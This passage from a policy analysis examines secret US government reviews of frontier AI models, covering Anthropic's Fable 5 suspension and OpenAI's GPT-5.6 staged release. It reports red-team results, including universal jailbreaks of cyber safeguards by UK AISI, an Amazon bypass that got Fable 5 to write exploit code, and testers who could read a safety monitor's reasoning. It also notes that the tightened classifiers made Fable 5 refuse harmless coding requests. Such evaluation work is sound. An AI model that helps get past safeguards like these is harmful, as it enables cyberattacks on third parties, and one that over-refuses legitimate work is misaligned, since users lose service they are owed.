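Officials told the companies that they would hold a public event about the framework later in August, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the text's publication in early September. On September 10, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had not yet released it. The text was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about the framework, including which models it covers and who has access to it. On December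 3, officials and AI companies met to set dates for a different document, the White House's AI accord, which is a voluntary pledge on internal controls and outside auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) does not mention the June framework.

### What has to stay secret

There are good reasons to keep the cyber tests secret. If the tasks were public, a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score would no longer measure how the model handles an unfamiliar target. The tasks might also reveal which weaknesses American agencies know about and which attacks worry them most. The case for keeping the exact threshold secret is weaker but still reasonable, because a developer that knew it could adjust a model to score just below it.

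These reasons apply to little of the framework. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and the White House has not claimed that the framework is classified. An official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified", the administration would not necessarily "broadcast them to everyone". That is true, but it isn't a reason to withhold this document. Rules on how early a company should make contact, how long the government may take to reply and how the two sides choose partners would not help anyone cheat on a test. Some details of how the government stores models could help a thief, but officials could remove those before publication.

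Tech Policy Press proposed a compromise in which the government keeps the tests classified but publishes a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether to expect a review. The screen would flag some harmless models and might miss a small model with unusual skills, so officials would have to keep updating it. It would still give developers earlier notice than a secret threshold does, so they could leave time for a review in their schedules.

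For now, a company outside the August meetings has to decide whether to volunteer for a process whose rules it has not seen. Semafor reported industry concern that such companies would stay away for this reason. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected to the whole arrangement in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), writing that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit group that wants enforceable federal rules, complained in another Fortune report (2026) that a rulebook does not work if only the technology companies know what is in it. If the framework contains a minimum review period, nobody outside the process can tell when a company has fallen short of it.

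### No minimum and no veto

The order as published sets no minimum review time. The Congressional Research Service listed this among the scheme's possible gaps, warning that a review might be too short to identify the risks, a major developer might decline to take part, or the criteria for covered models might be too narrow. It also noted that the order relies on existing funds and leaves unclear what resources agencies will have for technical work such as the benchmark. Limited resources could further reduce the time spent testing each model. If three companies offered models in the same month and the government had one team cleared to test them, each model might get only ten days of testing in a 30-day window.

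A minimum review period in a voluntary scheme would not force anyone to comply, but it could show companies what the government expects, as the European code's 20 business days do, and make shorter reviews visible as exceptions. The maximum mainly benefits companies, which can plan on the government's review not lasting for months. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for up to 30 days of government access. If many follow this advice, the maximum could become the usual period.

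The order also gives the testers no power to stop a release. The administration defends this as deliberate. Its spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security", in a statement to the New York Times reproduced by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The argument for this approach is that companies will share more, and sooner, with a government that cannot punish them for what it finds. CAISI's work gives this some support, since developers have repeatedly given it models with their safeguards removed, which they might be more reluctant to do if they feared a ban.

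The law also left the president few other options. Just Security argued that he could not have imposed a licensing system by order alone. He would have needed an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress, and without either the courts would quickly have blocked the system. A voluntary scheme could start within 60 days, while a statute might have taken years. These limits are a good reason to begin with a voluntary scheme, but a weaker reason for leaving out a recommended minimum or a promise by companies to answer the testers' findings before release, since neither would have needed a statute.

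Other critics think the scheme is too strong. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from late June, describes it as a preapproval system that is involuntary in practice, and cites the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached much the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The administration maintains that the order is voluntary. In July, the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model, according to Axios' *Inside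 the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

These critics and those who find the order too weak disagree less than they seem to. A company can refuse a review or ignore its results under the order, but it may sell to the government, need its goodwill in other disputes, and remember what happened to Anthropic. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Officials can therefore sometimes change a release date by asking. But they don't have to base their requests on what the testers found, and the company has no published standard to meet before it can go ahead. Officials could delay a model that did well in testing, or let a dangerous one through because its developer is on good terms with the White House.

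### The NSA's role and the choice of partners

If the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models reach it, one agency writes the standard and applies it. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, noted that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency and not to a civilian body such as NIST. There is a sensible case for the NSA, which knows more than almost any other organisation about how governments attack computer networks and can compare a model's methods with secret ones. The NSA also breaks into foreign systems, so it has its own interest in models that find new ways to do so. There is no evidence that this interest has influenced a decision, but because the tests, the threshold and the results are all classified, outsiders could not tell whether a decision was made carefully.

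The director's duty to consult other officials is a partial safeguard, and so is the involvement of several offices in the review, if Axios' sources are right, but all of them work for the same administration. Giving the tests to CAISI while the NSA set the threshold would have separated the two jobs, and CAISI already had the agreements and experience to run the tests.

The choice of trusted partners also raises a concern about favouritism. Early access can be worth a lot of money. A security firm that has a model a month before its competitors can find flaws and sell the repairs first, and a bank can protect itself before others can. The order states the purpose of early access but gives no criteria for choosing between two suitable applicants, and it does not require anyone to publish the list of partners. A firm that officials passed over could not rely on the order in court, because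 under section 5 the order creates no enforceable rights against the government. In August it was also unclear whether foreign governments could qualify.

Before the order, the developer alone chose who got early access. A company might prefer its largest customers, while officials are more likely to know which water utility or regional hospital is badly protected. A joint decision could correct the company's bias if the two sides have different interests, but it would do much less if both gain from rewarding the same well-connected firms. Publishing the list of recipients, even after general release, would let outsiders check which was happening.

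The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* accuses the White House of telling a few large companies the standards and leaving their competitors to guess. Stan made the same point about open-source developers, who were largely left out of the preview. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the scheme, so the disadvantage may be small for most of them. It is larger for a company whose next model might reach the threshold. If that company did not attend the meetings, it may discover that its model is covered after it has already announced a release date, whereas companies that attended can plan for a review months ahead.

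The order sets no minimum period of notice, and nothing public about CAISI's agreements indicates one. Under the order, the government may have a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. It is not public how long CAISI had the models it tested before the order. CAISI's testers often saw versions with reduced safeguards, and officials have asked for near-final models under the framework. The framework's full terms on access are not public. The order gives reviewers no power over the release date, although companies may find it hard to refuse if the administration asks them to wait.

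## Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5: one model held back, one stopped after release

In spring 2026, Anthropic twice had to decide how widely to release a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. On June 9 it made a slightly stronger model generally available as Claude Fable 5, with new safeguards to block dangerous uses. Three days later, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from all customers, and it stayed offline until July 1.

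### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes Mythos Preview's skill at security work to its general ability with code. The model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic wanted maintainers of important software to have the model first so they could fix such flaws before attackers found them. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic described the model in a 244-page model card and announced no plans to sell it. However, Anthropic hoped to offer similar capabilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards.

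The selected organisations received the model through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were all to use the model for defensive work, such as scanning their own code for flaws. Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the industry, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

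By June 2, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations to the project, after several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the US government.

Anthropic's project page does not say which officials the company told about Mythos Preview, or when. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated June 30, says the company had worked closely with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind Executive Order 14409. By that account, the work began around April 21, about two weeks after Mythos Preview was announced. It involved the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and national security agencies. Officials may have heard about Mythos Preview earlier through Anthropic's agreement with CAISI.

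### What early access can and cannot replace

Like other trusted partners, the Glasswing organisations had their own work, which was finding security flaws in their software. The 10,000 flaws are strong evidence of the model's ability, but they don't show whether safeguards would stop a malicious user. Partners needed a model that would carry out security work, so they weren't testing the blocks that Anthropic later built for the public. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the model because they offered it through their cloud services.

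The restricted release gave Anthropic about two months to develop safeguards before it offered similar capabilities to everyone. In the last month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers on this work. But outsiders seem to have been able to test the finished safeguards only shortly before the launch.

### Outside tests before June 9

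Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and only to Glasswing partners. The case for a general release therefore depended heavily on the classifiers. In its launch post, Anthropic said its priority was to release Fable safely and as soon as it could, even if the safeguards blocked too much.

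Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company ran most of the evaluations itself, and that outside evaluators' findings contributed to the launch decision. METR's tests supported the view that the model was well below human engineers at AI research and development. UK AISI tested early checkpoints for hacking ability. In one simulated company network, the model completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, as often as Mythos Preview.

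Other tests concerned jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A narrow jailbreak works for one kind of task, while a universal jailbreak opens up most or all of the blocked tasks. The system card gives these results for attacks on the cybersecurity safeguards:

| Tester | Target | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Jailbreak for single requests, partial success on longer tasks |
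| Gray Swan's public contest | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, some 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Gray Swan's private contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack, about five on another method | One attack on a browser flaw and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
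| 10a Labs | The classifiers, on a ransomware task | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |

UK AISI's result is the most worrying in the table. Its testers needed only hours to get answers to single requests about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. With about two more days, they sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps in a row, but they could not reliably get it through a complete long task. They described the results as interim, from a "compressed testing window", and were still testing when Anthropic released the model. They also warned against using the time they took as a measure of the safeguards' strength, because they had to adapt their methods to longer tasks during the testing.

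The contests involved much more effort, but most of it went into attacking Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards on Opus 4.8 and Fable were similar but not identical. Participants could not automate their attacks through direct access to the model, or go back a step after a block, as a real attacker might. Anthropic also says that the private contest was short, which limited the number of attempts on Fable itself.

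US officials also had some access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked with the US government, UK AISI and others in the weeks before launch, and that they spent thousands of hours together attacking the safeguards. The statement does not break down the hours or give the government's findings. The system card's account of these attacks names no US agency, although it leaves one tester unnamed.

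### The order of June 12 and the model's return

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) republished, the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

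The letter did not order Anthropic to cut off American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, while Anthropic says the order took effect immediately.

Anthropic later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

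On June 26, Lutnick allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In his second letter, which Tech Policy Press quoted, he wrote that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. The letter also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction until June 30, when Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

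According to the dates in Anthropic's statements and Lutnick's letters, the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and its customers got it back on the 19th day after the order. News reports and legal commentaries give lengths for the episode ranging from two to three weeks. The two letters were 14 days apart, though Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the gap as one week.

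Anthropic had in the meantime trained another classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The change also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic's own list has four:

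- It will give designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models, before broad release.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

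The first commitment addresses the weakness in the June launch most directly, because it gives officials the safeguards as well as the model. But it sets no minimum number of days and does not specify what happens if officials object to a release.

### Export law as a power over a released model

Export controls let the US government require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone reveals controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Lutnick's order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular item.

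It cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on items that could end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The law firm Mayer Brown pointed out that Commerce had not previously treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce had also long held that using software over the internet was not an export if the user received no technology or source code, and companies had relied on three BIS opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS did not already have it. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using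 rules about foreign military intelligence to justify a licence requirement for all foreigners worldwide.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the word "release". A deemed export requires the release of technology, but a Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The essay considers the counterargument that a foreign company could collect enough answers to train a similar model, a process called distillation that Anthropic has warned about. It finds this unconvincing because the same regulations exclude object code (the machine-readable form of a program) from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada made related arguments in a lawsuit on June 23.

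A review before release would have let Anthropic fix the flaw before anyone depended on the product. The order instead restricted people by nationality, although an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. By the time Anthropic learned of the restriction, it had, by its own description, hundreds of millions of users. The order had legal force, which outside testers lacked. The two legal grounds do not seem limited to models on general release, and the letter covered Mythos 5, which only selected partners had. Commerce could presumably send such a letter before a launch too.

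In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the June executive order. His warning added a legal threat to a voluntary scheme. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also said other departments had not done any review and that none was required.

In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members asked Lutnick what criteria Commerce had applied, when the government first raised its concerns with Anthropic, and whether it had asked the company to pause or fix the model before issuing the order. The answers would help show whether the order was a last resort. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said only that the government had given it verbal evidence.

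### How serious the flaw was

Anthropic's main defence is that the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing new. When the company repeated the work with other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one attack demonstration. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it says the technique bypassed only this safety margin. It argued that a general standard of recalling models over such flaws would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers.

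This is a strong argument about the particular flaw, but almost all the evidence for it comes from Anthropic. The company says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that was also CAISI's view when Lutnick sent the order, the order is hard to explain. Kessler told the committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that makes such evaluations. He would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Neither Kessler, in the testimony S&P Global reported, nor Anthropic, in its post, said whether CAISI tested the safeguards before or after the order.

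The administration's motives are harder to judge because of its earlier dispute with Anthropic. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms allowing the Pentagon to use them for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation the company is challenging in court. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the export order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by stressing how dangerous Mythos was. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

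Anthropic does not oppose a government power to block releases. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that month that the government should be able to stop models that third-party assessment finds unacceptably dangerous, with protection against arbitrary decisions. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein contrasts this proposal with what he calls a "standardless export letter" based on contested technical facts. Anthropic's position is sound even if the flaw was worse than it says, because a company cannot prepare for an unwritten standard.

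None of this shows that the review before June 9 was sufficient, and UK AISI's unfinished work is stronger evidence than Amazon's report that it was not. Within days, UK AISI's testers, using the launch version, had started to extend a jailbreak for single requests to longer attacks. Anthropic's launch post described this as progress towards a universal jailbreak, the kind the company considers most serious. Anthropic released the model before the testers could find out whether they would succeed. No one had found a universal jailbreak by June 30, so the decision to release may have been right, but Anthropic could not have known that on June 9.

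### Whether a longer window would have found it

With a few more weeks, someone would probably have found the Amazon technique or a similar one. Anthropic's account does not give the date when the Amazon researchers discovered it. If they worked only with the public version, they needed at most three days, so a capable team testing the launch safeguards could have found it in a short review. If they discovered it before the launch, a quick way to report it to Anthropic and the government would have mattered more than extra testing time. Anthropic has since opened a programme for researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks, and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

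Finding the flaw before release might not have delayed it. Anthropic launched the model knowing about UK AISI's jailbreak, which, judging by the published descriptions, went further than Amazon's. It would probably have classed the Amazon technique as minor and at most adjusted a classifier. Officials might have disagreed, but they and Anthropic could have had that argument before the model was released.

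They would have needed an agreed way to judge severity. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. Commerce might have scored it differently, but both sides could then have tested the point they disagreed on.

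The type of review also matters. The classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409 could have shown that the underlying model was dangerous, which Anthropic already said openly. They would not have found a weakness in the classifiers unless reviewers also had the finished safeguards and time to attack them.

Fable 5 was available for about three days before the suspension and came back on July 1, 22 days after its launch. If Anthropic had used those 22 days for outside review and released the model on July 1, its customers would have lost only about three days of use and avoided a sudden shutdown. Testers would have had roughly three weeks with the launch safeguards, somewhat less than the 20 business days in the European code of practice. However, Anthropic could not have foreseen the order, and three weeks of review would not have guaranteed that the government accepted the result.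 The company believes it is probably impossible to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a longer review would have found more flaws but could not have shown that none were left.

Anthropic does not say in its accounts how much notice officials had of Mythos Preview, and for Fable 5 it mentions only joint work with the US and UK governments in the weeks before launch. UK AISI based its interim findings on a few hours, and then about two days, of access to Fable 5's launch safeguards. Anthropic does not say how long US officials had them. UK AISI saw the final cybersecurity safeguards and early checkpoints of the model. Anthropic made the decision to hold back Mythos Preview. No outside tester is known to have controlled either model's release date, but the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch.

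## GPT-5.6 Sol: a limited release at the government's request

While Claude Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, a family of three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra costs less, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. At the US government's request, OpenAI released the models to only about 20 partners on June 26, 2026, and made them generally available 13 days later, on July 9. No law required OpenAI to agree, and officials had not yet finished the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409.

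### From the first briefing to general release

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the White House on June 3, the day after Trump signed the order. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils Sol Model Within ChatGPT 5.6* traces the testing and preview period back to that visit. That day, four private organisations also got access to the model to attack its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI showed officials its release plans and the models' capabilities before June 26, but the exact date is not public.

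Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported this on Thursday, June 25, and called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman had told his staff by then, but accounts differ on the day. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) says he told them on Wednesday, and a CNN report reposted by Hiru News says he sent a memo on Thursday, so he may have done both.

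OpenAI began the limited release on Friday, June 26. Its announcement mentions only "a small group" of partners; the figure of about 20 comes from press reports such as The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI expected the group to grow the following week.

Altman later said that the process involved Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. He called it a "collaborative back and forth", and Quartz (2026) reports that federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. CAISI did the evaluation, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The dates of these talks are not public either.

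*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the coming launch in a post on X late on Tuesday, July 7. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had lifted its restrictions, and general release followed on July 9. Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*, relaying Reuters, reports that OpenAI had postponed the general release in June. OpenAI's announcement does not give the original date, so the delay may not have been the same length as the 13-day limited release.

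### What OpenAI published and what Altman told his staff

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Read literally, this means only that officials received a list of names. Altman reportedly went much further in a memo to staff, saying the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The memo is not public, but Bloomberg and The Information both reported the claim, so it is probably accurate.

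OpenAI gave reporters a description somewhere between the two. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said it shared customer names and the government gave feedback. Feedback could mean anything from a passing comment to a refusal. The public record doesn't show whether officials rejected any customer, or whether OpenAI could have gone ahead with one they objected to.

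The two sides also described the end of the preview differently. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". An OpenAI spokesperson told the press that approval was not technically necessary, but that the White House had signalled it was comfortable with a wider release once testing was complete. Many news outlets simply reported that the government had approved the launch, and Moon (2026) was headlined *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

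As far as outsiders can tell, the White House is right about the law, because no report mentions an order or a licence requirement. But its statement is hard to reconcile with a memo in which Altman said the government was approving individual customers. OpenAI also had a strong reason to treat the request as more than advice, since the Commerce Department had forced Fable 5 off the market two weeks earlier. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives said on June 26 that the voluntary framework did not exist yet, and expresses doubt that working with the government on a launch was really voluntary in the meantime.

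### Who tested the models

Several groups used the models before July 9, for different purposes. Most of the public detail comes from OpenAI's July system card and the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.

| Who | Known access before July 9 | What they did | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Throughout | Automated and human attacks on the safeguards | Success rate of its best automated universal jailbreak cut from 10% to 0% |
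| Four private testing organisations | From June 3 (36 days) | Searched for universal jailbreaks | OpenAI says it dealt with every finding before launch |
| UK AISI | Dates not public | Attacked the safeguards in several rounds | Universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round |
| SecureBio | Before and after June 26, exact dates not public | Tested biological knowledge, then refusals | Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts |
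| About 20 partners | From June 26 (13 days) | Used the models for their own work | None |
| CAISI | Dates not public | Additional government tests | None |

OpenAI said on June 26 that people would attack the safeguards for two more weeks before general release. It had already finished much of its automated testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published that day, reports the same fall from 10% to 0% and the same total of more than 700,000 GPU hours as the July version. OpenAI planned to keep the automated attacks running, but the July card gives no separate result for the preview period.

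The private testers gained more from the wait. They had about 17 weekdays before the limited release and 26 before general release, so the wait gave them more than the 20 business days in the European code of practice. They could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, an AI system that reviews suspicious conversations, and see how its classifiers labelled each attempt, neither of which real attackers would see. OpenAI kept changing the safeguards in response to their reports, so the testers had less than the full 36 days with the final version.

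UK AISI's results gave less reason for confidence in the launch. Its testers often needed only hours to develop a universal jailbreak, and some of these attacks allowed the model to complete long tasks such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The attacks did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but UK AISI expected more testing to turn up similar attacks. Its testers knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and could follow the monitor's reasoning, so an outsider would probably need longer. Even so, OpenAI's cyber safeguards are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks. The company worries less about single-task jailbreaks because a serious hacking operation takes dozens or hundreds of steps.

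SecureBio tested the biology safeguards after the limited release. It found that Sol answered 99% of safe prompts correctly but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. OpenAI's July card summarises SecureBio's tests of the model's abilities but omits this result. The card's own scores for biology refusals and monitoring are identical to June's, so they provide no evidence that OpenAI tightened the safeguards in response.

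The partners, by contrast, were there to help OpenAI learn whether legitimate users could work normally with safeguards that sometimes paused or blocked their requests. OpenAI planned to use their feedback to reduce unnecessary blocks. That information is useful before a general release, but gathering it is closer to a product trial than an external review. A partner who complains about too many refusals may even push the company towards weaker safeguards.

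CAISI's work is the least documented. The July system card has separate sections for the work of UK AISI, SecureBio, METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular, but none for CAISI. Reports describe CAISI's tests as "additional", which suggests that it had already examined the model. That would fit a New York Times report, cited in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, that OpenAI and four other companies had given the government early access to their latest models before the June order. If the additional tests began with the preview, CAISI had at most 11 days before OpenAI announced the launch.

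### What changed before July 9

In June, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient "for the preview period", and in July it judged them sufficient for general availability. OpenAI also wrote in the July card that it was taking a more conservative approach, and that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. Users can retry blocked requests on a weaker model.

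The introduction to the June card contains no such passage, so OpenAI may have tightened the safeguards during the preview. But the company compares Sol with earlier models, not with the version of Sol that partners received on June 26. In one of OpenAI's own tests, the monitoring system caught 81.6% of high-risk cyber examples in the June card and 80.6% in the July card, so any tightening must have affected something that this test doesn't measure well.

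Altman's account implies that OpenAI also made changes to satisfy federal reviewers. The reviewers' concerns and OpenAI's responses to them are not public. The clearest published example of a finding that led to a fix comes from UK AISI's jailbreaks, but OpenAI does not say how many rounds of jailbreak testing took place after June 26.

### Review or rationing

The request reportedly concerned who could use the models. Approving a list of customers limits access, but officials don't learn from it whether a model is dangerous or whether its safeguards work.

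The limit also covered all three models, including Luna, which scored below GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's internal hacking challenges. Ordinary customers already had GPT-5.5, so keeping Luna from the public for 13 days made little sense as a precaution against hacking, unless someone doubted Luna's safeguards in particular. It is not public whether officials asked for the limit on all three models or OpenAI preferred to launch them together.

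CAISI tested the model before the wider release, and OpenAI's engineers answered its questions. The limited release probably gave time for this review. Outsiders can see some of what the private testers and UK AISI did in that time, but they cannot connect any specific safety improvement to CAISI's evaluation.

OpenAI could have gained the same time by giving the models only to testers until July 9. Giving partners early access is easier to justify if they were mostly defenders who used the time to fix their own systems, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. OpenAI's announcement does not name the partners or describe what kind of organisations they were.

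### The security case

The government said it was concerned about security, particularly hacking. Officials feared that rivals such as China and Russia might use advanced models for espionage or military operations, according to a Reuters report that Outlook Business relayed.

UK AISI's capability tests support some of this concern. Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them. Irregular found a much smaller improvement. In its tests of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current software and devices, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and none of the 9 hardest. Irregular judged Sol's hacking abilities equal to GPT-5.5's or slightly stronger. OpenAI placed Sol below the Critical threshold because the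 model could not produce a complete working attack on well-protected software alone, although it found flaws and parts of attacks in such software, including web browsers.

Together these results justify some caution. Limiting the release to 20 known organisations was also a sensible way to guard against foreign misuse, because a hostile intelligence service could not easily get access to the model. That protection ended on July 9. OpenAI then had to rely on its safeguards to keep such users from the dangerous capabilities, and UK AISI had broken those safeguards in every round of testing.

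### OpenAI's objection and the missing rules

OpenAI agreed to the limit and criticised it in the same announcement. It said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the limit a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability within weeks. In a memo quoted by The Information, Altman called the arrangement "not our preferred long-term model".

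OpenAI's best argument is that broad access currently helps defence more than offence, because models are better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. But OpenAI also earns money from broad access, and a 13-day delay is a small drawback when it allows a closer look at a model whose safeguards were still failing. Delays would be a more serious problem if every new model had to wait and nobody knew for how long.

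The limited release drew the same complaint about informal licensing as the executive order had. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the regime had "no consistent rules", as Roytburg and Nolan report.

There is good evidence that officials had no consistent criteria. On June 22, four days before the preview, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model that rivalled Claude Mythos. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found that the update drew far less political pushback than Anthropic had faced. OpenAI announced the update as part of its work with security companies and researchers, which may explain some of the difference.

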